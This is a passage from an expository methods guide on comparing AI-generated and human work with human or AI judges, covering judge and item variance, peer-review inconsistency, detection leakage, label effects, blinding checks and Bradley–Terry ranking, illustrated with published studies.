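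High agreement doesn't show that judges are good. In the short-story study, the lay judges' reliability ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement, while AI models used as judges mostly scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The AI models may have agreed more only because they had more habits in common. Kim and colleagues found that two different AI reviewers made overlapping criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

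### Thousands of comparisons from a few people

Suppose ten judges each compare every one of 20 AI poems with every one of 20 human poems, and the AI poems win 56% of the 4,000 comparisons. If these were independent coin tosses, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, and the AI's lead would look certain.

But they come from only ten people and 40 poems. A judge who dislikes AI-style verse will vote against it hundreds of times, and an unusually good AI poem will win most of its 200 comparisons. Suppose that judges' personal win rates for AI poems have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the poems' win rates have one of 15 points. The standard error of the overall win rate is then about

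√(10²/10 + 15²/20 + 15²/20) ≈ 5.7 points

The three terms represent the judges, the AI poems and the human poems. The margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 11 points, so the result is compatible with anything from 45% to 67%. Asking the same judges to repeat all 4,000 comparisons would hardly change the margin. Doubling the number of judges would reduce it to about 10 points, and doubling the number of poems from each source would reduce it to 9.

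To allow for this, researchers can treat both the judges and the items as random samples from larger groups. They usually use a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary from judge to judge and from item to item, and widens the margin of error to reflect that variation. When judges give scores, the model should allow the gap between AI and human work to differ from judge to judge, because some people like AI writing more than others do. Adjusting only for how harshly each judge marks would miss this. A simpler method is to draw judges and items at random from the data, with repeats allowed, recalculate the result, and do this thousands of times to see how much it varies.

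Many studies allow for differences between judges but not between the items they judge. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared human and AI titles for 50 papers and preferred the AI title in 61.8% of 1,049 comparisons. The analysis allowed for differences between raters. Sixteen of the 21 favoured the AI titles overall, which would happen about 1% of the time if raters were equally likely to lean either way. The preference therefore probably extends to similar raters, but the reported analysis doesn't show how much the result would vary with a different 50 papers.

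Allowing for differences between items can greatly increase the standard error. Chen and colleagues used 453,865 judgments by 9,152 people to estimate how much more often people believed that a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. The difference was 22 points, with a standard error of 0.4 when the analysis allowed only for differences between people. Allowing for differences between the 50 pictures as well raised the standard error to 1.3, but the effect was large enough to remain clear. Discarding nine-tenths of the people would have reduced precision by about as much.

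Porter and Machery's second experiment had far fewer items. The 230 readers who were not told who wrote the poems gave 2,300 ratings of overall quality, but to only five AI poems and five human ones. Even if every AI poem had scored higher than every human poem, a random split of the ten poems into two groups of five would produce that result once in 252 times. That would be fairly strong evidence, but much weaker than 2,300 independent ratings could provide. The calculation also wouldn't correct for the choice of poets.

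### How often human panels contradict each other

A verdict on AI work is easier to interpret if we know how consistently the same kind of panel judges human work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for the 882 papers in the 2021 experiment, which the reviewers did not know was taking place. The table counts withdrawn papers as rejected.

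| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. That rate counts all submissions, most of which both committees rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The figure for 2014 was 49.5%, from a much smaller sample. If the committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, each would have rejected about 77% of the other's choices, so the reviewers did considerably better than chance.

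Some authors wrote fuller replies to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have increased the disagreement. But many of the papers were borderline. When the organizers showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had said, 48% of those who responded said the paper could have gone either way, 45% stood by their own decision and 7% thought the other committee was right. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), the organizers' reanalysis of the 2014 experiment, attributes the inconsistency to subjective differences between reviewers. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so agreement within a panel doesn't guarantee that another panel would agree.

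Reviewers also seem to disagree often outside NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews at ICLR, and its simulated committees of three reviewers disagreed about as often as real committees at NeurIPS in 2021. For peer review in general, Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, in *Silicon Reviewers*, put agreement between reviewers at about 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and say that different reviewers would reverse a quarter of funding decisions.

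If a conference like NeurIPS accepts an AI paper, a second committee might not. A second committee would accept only about half of the human papers that the first accepted, and about 15% of those it rejected. Acceptance is therefore useful evidence about the AI paper, but weaker than "passed peer review" suggests. It is weaker still at a venue that accepts most submissions, like the workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist's papers.

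A rejection is also weak evidence that an AI paper is bad, since one committee rejected half of the human papers that the other accepted. Awards are even less consistent. The 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 of the papers for special presentations, but agreed on only three. If an AI paper won such a distinction, other reviewers might well not have chosen it. The best remedy is to send the same AI and human papers to several panels and report how often each kind succeeds. If a second panel rejects half of the accepted AI papers and half of the accepted human ones, the AI papers' success depends no more on the choice of panel than the human papers' does.

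### Volunteers, authors and rivals

People who volunteer to judge AI work may have stronger feelings about it than those who don't, and hiding the labels doesn't fully solve this. Chen and colleagues analysed pictures from an online test that a blog's readers chose to take. Among the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. A test of only enthusiasts could therefore have given a result 13 points higher than a test of only sceptics. However, the readers gave their opinions after the test, so the pictures may have influenced some of those opinions.

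Researchers can reduce this problem by listing everyone who qualifies as a judge, inviting a random sample, paying them, and reporting how many accepted. They can also ask about attitudes to AI in an earlier survey, mixed with other questions to hide its purpose. By contrast, Marklová and colleagues recruited students and their own friends and acquaintances. Such a sample may be good enough for a first test of whether readers can recognise AI stanzas, but it is a poor basis for estimating what Czech readers like.

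Judges who co-wrote the study know what result would help it, and they may recognise their system's style. The evaluators in the study of Reddit medical answers by Ayers and colleagues were co-authors. In *Deep-speare* (2018), which introduced an early poetry generator, the only expert judge was a literature professor who was also the paper's last author. He rated 120 unlabelled quatrains and gave the full system higher marks for rhyme and meter than the human poets. His ratings also suggested that the system's focus on form had made its poems less readable, so he wasn't simply favouring it, but readers can't tell how much of his praise an outsider would have repeated. The remedy is to use outside judges who don't know what the researchers hope to find. If only the authors have the necessary expertise, an outsider should at least grade a random part of the work, and the study should report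 both sets of grades.

Judges may also compete with the people they grade. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 28 writers judged one another's texts, though never their own. A writer who marks down a rival's text helps the AI text beside it, even without knowing that an AI is involved. A writer who suspects AI may instead favor the human text to defend the profession. In *PoeLM* (2022), a study of computer-generated Spanish verse, some volunteers both wrote and ranked poems, but again not their own. Barring judges from grading their own work prevents the most obvious conflict, but they still grade their rivals. Using equally qualified judges who wrote nothing for the study would remove the direct competition. Where too few such judges are available, researchers can have them grade some of the same items as the competing writers and compare the verdicts.

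The conflict of interest is especially strong when judges compare an AI's work with their own. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, had researchers grade an AI agent's attempts at questions from their own unpublished papers. A fairer test would have other specialists in the field grade the AI's paper and the researchers' paper without being told which is which, and use the original researchers only to check facts.

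## Keeping the source hidden and testing whether it stayed hidden

Lecturers may be able to tell which essays an AI wrote even after researchers remove the authors' names. *Detection leakage* occurs when judges can identify the source of an unlabelled item from cues in the item itself. For example, a lecturer may notice that five of the 25 essays share a tidy structure and contain no spelling mistakes, and conclude that an AI wrote them. If she marks them down for that reason, her grades no longer measure only the quality of the essays. Researchers can remove some of these cues, but they also need to find out what judges still worked out about the source and how much it could have changed the result.

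### What gives AI text away

Matching the items' layout and length removes the most obvious cues. Cues in the writing itself are harder to remove, and people who often write with AI are good at spotting them.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had nine people judge 60 articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. The four people who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written but also 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance. The five who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 4% of the human ones. These five judged 300 articles in all, including some that an AI had paraphrased or disguised, and their majority vote was wrong on only one.

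The experienced group looked for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", for formulaic sentences, and for vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that journalists repeat "says", while AI models switch to "notes" or "explains". The inexperienced group took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Skill at spotting one model's writing may not carry over to another's, since one of the five experienced people missed every disguised article by OpenAI's o1-pro. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different telltale signs.

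Matching the texts on measurable features may not hide their source either. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 21 people a chatbot to help them write opinion pieces and warned about half of them that software would check the texts for AI. Judges compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time, although the two groups' texts were similar in vocabulary, sentence structure and other measured features. This is weak evidence, because the 1,999 choices covered only 41 texts and one warned writer, who never used the chatbot, accounts for about half of the warned group's lead.

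### What a review of 30 studies found

Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can identify AI-generated text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. In six they concluded that people could, and in the other seven they drew no clear conclusion. Ramos also calculated margins of error for 34 estimates of accuracy. All three estimates for voices were clearly above chance, as were three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text. Average accuracy was 58% for application statements, academic manuscripts and essays, the texts most like those in a blinded insertion study.

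The count for text is probably too low. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges and ignored how many items each one judged. In one study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Under this method, even a perfect score from two judges would not count as clearly above chance. The averages also mix people who know AI writing well with people who don't, a difference that mattered greatly in the experiment by Russell and colleagues. Because Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, the review may also have missed relevant studies.

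Telling judges that AI may be present can make detection easier. In a small study that Ramos includes, 21 women chatted with a partner who was either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. Judges may also improve with practice. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, found no overall ability to identify AI writing, but accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items. It fell again after about 30 items, as tired participants increasingly answered "fake". Giving each judge the items in a different random order keeps such changes from favouring one source.

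### Whether beliefs about the source change ratings

Leakage distorts a comparison only if there is a *label effect*, a change in a rating caused by believing that an AI or a human made the item. A lecturer who recognises every AI essay but grades it exactly as she would a student's does not distort the comparison.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments, 16 on creative writing with about 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024. Disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings of identical text by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to reduce this penalty, for instance by describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably.

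Such a penalty can change which text people prefer. In Haverals's experiment, participants who saw no labels chose GPT-4's version over Queneau's 55.3% of the time. True labels reduced this to 47.8%, and swapped labels raised it to 61.5%.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labelling a story as human or AI writing had no reliable effect on readers' ratings. An AI model wrote two stories of about 200 words, and the experimenters randomly told readers that a human had written them, that an AI had written them, or nothing about the author. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Readers believed the labels, typically estimating that the human had spent 148 minutes on the story and the AI six.

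This result is consistent with the larger experiments. With 254 readers in three groups, the difference of 0.20 points between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of about 0.44. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.29 points, which is within that margin. Todasco and Cesare also found that readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, while readers with a high opinion showed no such preference. The label's effect may therefore depend on which judges the researchers recruit.

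The effect of thinking a work is AI-made may also depend on whether judges believe the pool is mixed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Calling a profile AI-written lowered readers' trust only if they thought the set contained both AI-written and human-written profiles. Judges who know that a review pool mixes AI and human work are in the same position as those readers.

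Reviewers who suspect that some of the work is AI-generated may also score all of it lower. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski had 73 people rate the quality of peer reviews. They told half the raters that AI might be involved and asked them to identify AI-generated reviews. Those raters gave an average score of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 from the other half, although only 39% of their guesses were right. Looking for AI may have made them more critical of everything they read. Fewer items would then reach a fixed pass mark, but the gap between AI and human work wouldn't necessarily change.

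### Research plans in physics and astronomy

The study by Liu and colleagues shows how much carefully standardised texts can still reveal about their source. It included one human plan and three AI plans for each of eight research projects. The human planners were graduate students or postdocs who worked on the topic and used no AI. A student from outside the specific field gave ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek the same title, background and goal that the human planner had received, and kept each model's first output unchanged.

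All 32 plans had the same four headings and described the method in at most five steps and under 300 words. The researchers had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in the human plans and gave every plan the same visual format. Four of the paper's authors, all faculty members or senior postdocs, reviewed the whole set. For each plan, they first guessed whether a human or an AI wrote it (the *origin guess*), then scored its clarity, methods, resources and feasibility from 1 to 5.

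Reviewers identified the source correctly about 77% of the time overall, with individual accuracy ranging from 59% to 88%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of leakage here because three-quarters of the plans came from AI, so a reviewer who always answered "AI" would have been right 75% of the time. Better evidence of leakage is that reviewers answered "AI" for 79% of the AI plans but only 28% of the human ones.

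Reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited no papers, set round-number deadlines or listed irrelevant tools. They suspected a human when a plan cited papers by author and year, said "we", or used a field's slang, such as "donuts". The researchers could have removed some of these cues, for example by telling all the writers to leave out citations. But well-chosen citations are part of a good plan, so removing them would hide some of the quality the reviewers were judging. Some guesses had little to do with the text. One reviewer answered "AI" for a plan because they had "already selected two humans".

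Two choices by the researchers may have affected the result. They asked reviewers to give each plan's origin before its score, so a reviewer who had just written "AI" scored the plan with that belief in mind, which could have strengthened any label effect. They also used ChatGPT to correct the human plans. This removed mistakes that would have identified a human writer, but it may have added phrases typical of AI, so the human plans could have become either harder or easier to recognise. The corrections may also have raised the human plans' scores, since reviewers were no longer reading exactly what the human writers had written.

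### How large the bias could be

The human reviewers' nearly equal averages, 3.51 for the AI plans and 3.52 for the human ones, could hide a label effect. Suppose that each reviewer took half a point off any plan that she believed an AI had written. The AI plans would lose 0.79 × 0.5 points on average and the human plans 0.28 × 0.5, so the bias against AI would be

(0.79 − 0.28) × 0.5 = 0.51 × 0.5 ≈ 0.26 points

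This penalty is about 25 times the observed difference of 0.01. Without it, the AI plans would have led by about a quarter of a point.

| Points taken off a plan believed to be AI-written | Bias against AI | AI's lead without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (a bonus for AI) | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Nobody measured the label effect for these reviewers, but half a point is plausible. In the poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, readers rated poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that a named poet, rather than an AI program, had written them. That is equivalent to 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The physicists' penalty for AI work may have been smaller, because they scored plans on set criteria and because the poetry labels also named famous poets.

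The calculation treats each guess as if the reviewer were certain of it. A reviewer who is only 55% sure that an AI wrote a plan will probably deduct fewer points than one who is certain. Chance also matters about as much as the possible bias. There were only eight human plans, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.59, so their average has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The scores are compatible with a modest lead for either the AI or the humans.

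### What the AI reviewers' scores mean

The two main AI reviewers identified the source of every plan, so their scores could reflect the plans' quality, the reviewers' knowledge of who wrote them, or both. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans an average of 4.47 and the human plans 3.59. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave the AI plans 4.41 and the human plans 3.47. The gap remained when an AI reviewer scored the plans before guessing their source, but that model could still have recognised the AI plans while scoring them.

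Liu and colleagues call this gap a pro-AI bias. That assumes the human reviewers were closer to the truth, but they might have hidden a real AI lead by penalising plans they recognised as AI-written. But to turn a lead of 0.9 points into a tie, they would have had to deduct about 0.9 / 0.51 ≈ 1.8 points from each plan they thought was AI-written. That is nearly half the 1-to-5 range and far more than the penalties in the experiments above. The human and AI reviewers therefore probably disagreed about the plans themselves. For example, both AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans the highest average, while the human reviewers gave them the lowest.

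The AI reviewers' preference probably doesn't come from favouring the AI label either. The AI judges tested by Haverals chose GPT-4's text 64.1% of the time when it was labelled as human but only 29.8% when it was correctly labelled as AI, a stronger penalty than people showed. If the AI reviewers of the physics plans had the same bias, it would have lowered the AI plans' scores. They may instead prefer the way AI models write and organise a plan, since the gap was widest for clarity and structure, where the AI plans got nearly full marks. But the two studies used different models and very different texts, so the AI reviewers of the physics plans may have responded to the label differently.

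### A test that most guessers pass

Some tests of blinding are so lenient that judges who can often identify the AI's work still count as unable to. In the study of rare-disease case reports by Chu and colleagues, 32 experienced clinicians each saw five pairs of unlabelled reports. Each pair contained one published report and one from the AI system, and the clinicians had to say which was the AI's. The researchers counted clinicians as not consistently identifying the source if they were right about three pairs or fewer, and 26 of the 32 fell into this group.

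The table shows how often clinicians of different ability would meet the standard.

| True accuracy | Chance of three or fewer correct out of five | Expected number out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 81% | 26 |
| 60% | 66% | 21 |
| 70% | 47% | 15 |
| 80% | 26% | 8 |
| 90% | 8% | 3 |

A clinician who can pick out the AI's report 70% of the time would still count as unable to do so consistently in almost half of such tests. If all 32 clinicians had that ability, the researchers could report that about half of them failed to identify the source consistently, even though the reports often gave away their source.

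The observed count suggests that most of the clinicians were close to guessing. Chu and colleagues note that a guesser would meet the standard 81.25% of the time, which is exactly the observed share. If every clinician had been 60% accurate, the chance of 26 or more meeting it would have been only about 5%. The number of correct answers out of all 160 would have been a better measure, but the paper doesn't report it. Guessing would give about 80, with a margin of error of 13, so a total of 96, or 60%, would have been clear evidence of leakage.

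The reports did contain some cues to their source. Four AI judges given the same kind of task picked out the AI's report 63.9% of the time on average.

### Measures from medical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients work out whether they are taking the drug or the placebo. *Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (2009) recommends asking people to guess which treatment was given and describes two ways to summarise the answers. Bang's index is the share of correct guesses in a group minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" counted as neither. It is 0 for pure guessing and 1 if everyone is right. In the physics study it would be 0.58 for the AI plans and 0.44 for the human ones, which average to the 0.51 used above. The other measure, James' index, depends heavily on how many people answer "don't know".

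Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue that both indexes have considerable weaknesses. In 2010, the CONSORT guidelines for reporting medical trials dropped their advice to report such tests, partly because of doubts about what the tests show. If the drug works, a patient may guess from her recovery alone that she took it.

The same thing can happen when judges guess who wrote a text. In the poetry data, Chen and colleagues found that readers, who rated each poem before guessing its source, were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a poem to a human for each extra point they gave it. If readers assume good poems are human, and the human poems really are better, they will guess correctly more often even if nothing else reveals the source. Such guesses reflect what readers thought of the poems and are not evidence of a leak.

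Researchers can check for this by comparing guesses among items with similar scores. If judges label 75% of the AI items "AI" but only 30% of the human items with the same scores, something other than perceived quality probably revealed the source. In the physics study, the AI and human plans had almost equal average scores, so perceived quality alone is unlikely to explain the 51-percentage-point gap in guesses.

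An apparent label effect can also arise because judges guess the source from the quality of the work. Suppose that half of all items deserve a 4 and half a 2, and that judges score them correctly whatever their source. If they guess "human" for 80% of the good items and 20% of the weak ones, the items they believe to be human will average 3.6 and those they believe to be AI will average 2.4. The 1.2-point difference looks like a large penalty for AI, even though the judges' beliefs had no effect on their scores.

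### A procedure for testing the blinding

A study could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before the study, ask a few people who often write with AI to pick out the AI items and name the cues they used. Remove the cues that have nothing to do with quality.
2. Have the judges score the whole pool before asking them who made each item, and don't announce the question in advance.
3. Record each guess with the judge's confidence and reasons, and allow "don't know".
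4. Report how often judges guessed "AI" for the AI items and for the human items, both overall and for each judge.
5. Compare the scores of AI and human items that received the same guess.
6. Show the same items to a separate group of judges with randomly assigned labels, to measure the label effect.

Asking judges to guess the source after each score would be easier, but they would then be looking for AI while scoring every later item. Waiting until the end avoids this, but a judge who remembers giving an item a high score may choose the guess that seems to fit it.

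A reviewer's confidence in their guess about the source helps show how strongly that belief could have affected their score, but it is a poor guide to whether the guess was right. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, people who did little better than chance rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for those who were nearly always right.

Comparing only plans that reviewers attributed to the same source partly removes the effect of that belief on the scores. If reviewers thought an AI wrote every plan in a group, that belief is unlikely to explain why the real AI plans in it scored higher than the human ones. If AI plans scored higher in both the "AI" and "human" groups but not overall, a penalty for plans believed to be AI-written may have hidden their lead. However, the groups are not fair samples. The human plans that reviewers mistook for AI may have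 been the blandest ones, which would make the human work look weaker than it is.

Random labels avoid this problem because the researchers, not the judges, decide which items carry which label. The poetry experiment included groups with random labels, so we can estimate the bias directly. Readers who saw no labels guessed "AI" for 39% of the AI poems and 45% of the human ones. The label effect was 0.81 points, so this difference in guesses would have favoured the AI poems by about 0.05 points (0.06 × 0.81). The AI poems led by 1.12 points, so beliefs about who wrote them explain almost none of that lead.

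## Choosing between ratings, rankings and forced choices

Researchers must decide what to ask the judges. A lecturer, for example, can grade each essay, rank all of them, or pick the better one from each pair. The same opinions can appear as a narrow lead in one format and a large lead in another.

### What each format records

Suppose a lecturer thinks an AI essay deserves 71 marks, one student's essay 69 and another student's 40. Ratings would show the AI essay two marks ahead of one student's and 31 ahead of the other's. A ranking would show only the order of the three essays. In a *forced choice*, the judge must pick one of two items and can't declare a tie. The AI essay would be picked over both students' essays, for a win rate of 100%.

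Only ratings show how large each gap is and whether an essay passes, but a mark of 65 doesn't mean the same thing to every lecturer. Suppose one lecturer marks ten points lower than another. If both grade every essay, the gap between the AI and student averages doesn't change. If they divide the essays, and the harsher lecturer happens to get four of the five AI essays but only half of the students', the AI average falls by three marks relative to the students'.

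Judges also tend to use only part of a scale. A lecturer who rarely marks above 75 may give a good essay 74 and a superb one 75. In the physics study, the AI reviewers gave the AI plans nearly full marks for clarity and structure, which left little room to show that one plan was clearer than another. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which compared formats for judging computer-generated gestures, recommends labelling every point on the scale and showing judges poor and excellent examples before they begin.

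Standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models. Visitors can pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher too, so newcomers don't explain the whole rise. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People had raised their standard for an acceptable answer but still preferred the same models. If a study compared this year's ratings of AI essays with last year's ratings of student essays, such a change could look like a difference in quality.

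### Why comparisons are often more consistent

A judge who compares two essays doesn't need to remember what a score of 65 means. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. Each expert scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when derived from scores (0.697).

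Comparisons can also be more accurate. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers estimated quantities, such as the distance between two cities, while others only said which of two quantities was larger. Workers who compared distances got the order wrong 17% of the time, while the order inferred from the other workers' estimates was wrong 46% of the time. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. For counting spelling mistakes, they were 40% and 46%, so the advantage can be small. Comparing was also faster, partly because each pair needed one answer instead of two.

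A choice between two items doesn't show how far apart they are. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing both ratings and comparisons on a few items with known answers, and using comparisons if they are accurate enough to make up for the missing information.

### Rankings and the rest of the pool

In a Cambridge mathematics exam of about 1863, the top student scored 7,634 marks and the runner-up 4,123. A ranking would have recorded them as first and second, just as it would if they had been one mark apart.

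A rank also depends on which other items are included. If an AI essay ranks first and a student's essay second, adding four AI essays that fall between them pushes the student's essay down to sixth, even though it hasn't changed. The AI Scientist's successful paper would probably have ranked lower among main conference submissions than it did at the workshop.

A direct choice between two essays avoids this problem because the judge doesn't have to consider the rest of the pool. But a source's overall win rate still depends on which essays its work is compared with.

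### What happens to the ties

Suppose judges who are allowed to declare ties prefer the AI's essay in 45% of comparisons and the student's in 15%, and declare a tie in the other 40%. Researchers can report three different win rates for the AI from these votes:

| Treatment of ties | AI win rate |
|---|---|
| Count each tie as half a win | 65% |
| Leave the ties out | 75% |
| Count each tie as a win, as *GDPval* did | 85% |

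Suppose judges prefer the AI's work in 45% of comparisons, prefer the human's in 15%, and see no real difference in the other 40%. If the researchers ban ties and the judges choose at random when they see no real difference, the AI will win about 65% of comparisons. If the judges all slightly prefer the AI's tidier paragraphs and choose on that basis instead, it will win 85%. Readers might then think the AI was far superior, although the judges saw a real difference in its favour in fewer than half of the comparisons.

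Researchers can avoid this by letting judges say how much better an item is. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare scientific texts with AI paraphrases on a graded scale. The raters consistently favoured the paraphrases for clarity, but only by a moderate amount, which a forced choice would have hidden. However, they were less confident about the intermediate points of the scale, so the size of the preference is less reliable than its direction.

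### From a win rate to the size of a difference

Under some assumptions, researchers can convert a win rate into an estimate of the size of the difference in quality. The usual measure is *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If AI essays average 65 marks and student essays 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, *d* is 0.5.

Now pick one AI essay and one student essay at random. If both sets of marks follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between the two marks is also normal. Its average is *d*σ. Its standard deviation is √2 × σ, because the variances of the two marks add. The AI essay wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

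win rate = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a win rate of 75%, *d* / √2 must be 0.674, so *d* is about 0.95.

| Win rate | *d* | Gap in marks if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 18.1 |

Researchers often call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these labels are arbitrary. At a *d* of 0.95, which counts as large, the student's essay still wins one comparison in four.

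The standard deviation in the formula covers everything that varies between comparisons, including the judges' own inconsistency. Take two essays whose true quality differs by five marks, and suppose that a judge's impression of each essay is off by a random error. The win rate of the better essay then depends heavily on the size of that error:

| Standard deviation of the judge's error, in marks | Win rate of the better essay |
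|---|---|
| 14 | 60% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 2.8 | 90% |
| 1 | over 99.9% |

The gap in quality is five marks in every row, so the same two essays could produce a 60% win rate among hurried readers and a 90% win rate among careful specialists. A small difference becomes a near-certain win when every judge notices it. Random error usually pulls a win rate toward 50% but not past it, so it is unlikely to explain cases where two groups of judges favour opposite sides, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts and lay readers did before fine-tuning. Researchers can estimate the error by showing judges some pairs twice and counting how often they change their minds.

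Combining votes has the same effect as making judges more careful. If each of five judges has a 60% chance of choosing the AI essay in every pair, the majority will choose it 68% of the time. Readers should therefore check whether a win rate counts individual votes or majorities.

The formula can be wrong when the marks don't follow bell curves. Suppose that nine students in ten get 65, the tenth gets 15, and every AI essay gets 63. The AI's average is three marks higher than the students' average of 60, but its win rate is only 10%. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, tested the conversion on simulated data and found that it could be substantially biased when the data were lopsided or one group varied more than the other. When every essay has a rating, it is safer to report the gap in marks and count the share of pairs that each side wins.

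### The Bradley–Terry model

The 25 essays in the history study form 300 possible pairs, and the lecturers may have time for only some of them. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the choices they do make into one scale of strength. If two items have strengths *a* and *b*, the model gives the first item this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

A strength advantage of 1.1 means odds of three to one, or a 75% win rate. If essay A is 1.1 above essay B, and B is 1.1 above essay C, the model predicts that A will beat C at odds of nine to one, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C directly. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the judges' choices most probable.

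The model adjusts for the strength of each essay's opponents, since an essay that faced mostly weak ones will have a win rate that overstates its quality. It also uses indirect evidence. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a single comparison can change the estimated order of two items that weren't part of it.

The model uses only differences in strength, so adding ten to every essay's strength doesn't change its predictions. The scale therefore has no pass mark, and the strongest essay in the pool may still be poor. The model also can't compare two groups of essays unless judges have compared members of one group with members of the other, directly or through a chain of other essays. Finally, it gives each essay only one number, so it can't reproduce results in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

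### Contracts professors and two AI models

Salinas and colleagues used forced choices and the Bradley–Terry model in their study of contracts professors. Of the 60 professors invited, 16 took part, from 14 American law schools. Their 40 questions were the kind first-year students ask after class, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical situations, and policy.

Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written. The researchers asked for answers that would take no more than three minutes to write, if possible without research. They gave the same questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Google's NotebookLM, which could search the casebook. To match the usual length of the professors' answers, they told both AI systems to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it.

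In August 2025, the professors judged pairs of unlabelled answers, choosing the one they would rather give to a student. They never judged their own answers. Every pair contained at least one AI answer, so professors' answers never competed directly with each other. The 2,918 comparisons gave these results:

| Measure | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other side | 75.33% | 24.67% |
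| Range of individual win rates | 74.75% and 75.92% | 2.96% to 51.15% |
| Average rate of harmful flags | 3.53% | 12.06% |
| Range of individual flag rates | 3.41% and 3.64% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

If the formula's conditions held, a 75.33% win rate would mean a *d* of about 0.97. The AI's lead was similar in all four categories. All 16 professors chose the AI's work over their colleagues' work more than half the time, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. If professors were equally likely to lean either way, all 16 would favor the AI about once in 65,000 times. The direction of the result is therefore secure for professors like these. Its size is less certain, because the published margins of error treat every vote as independent, although judges with similar training tend to make the same errors.

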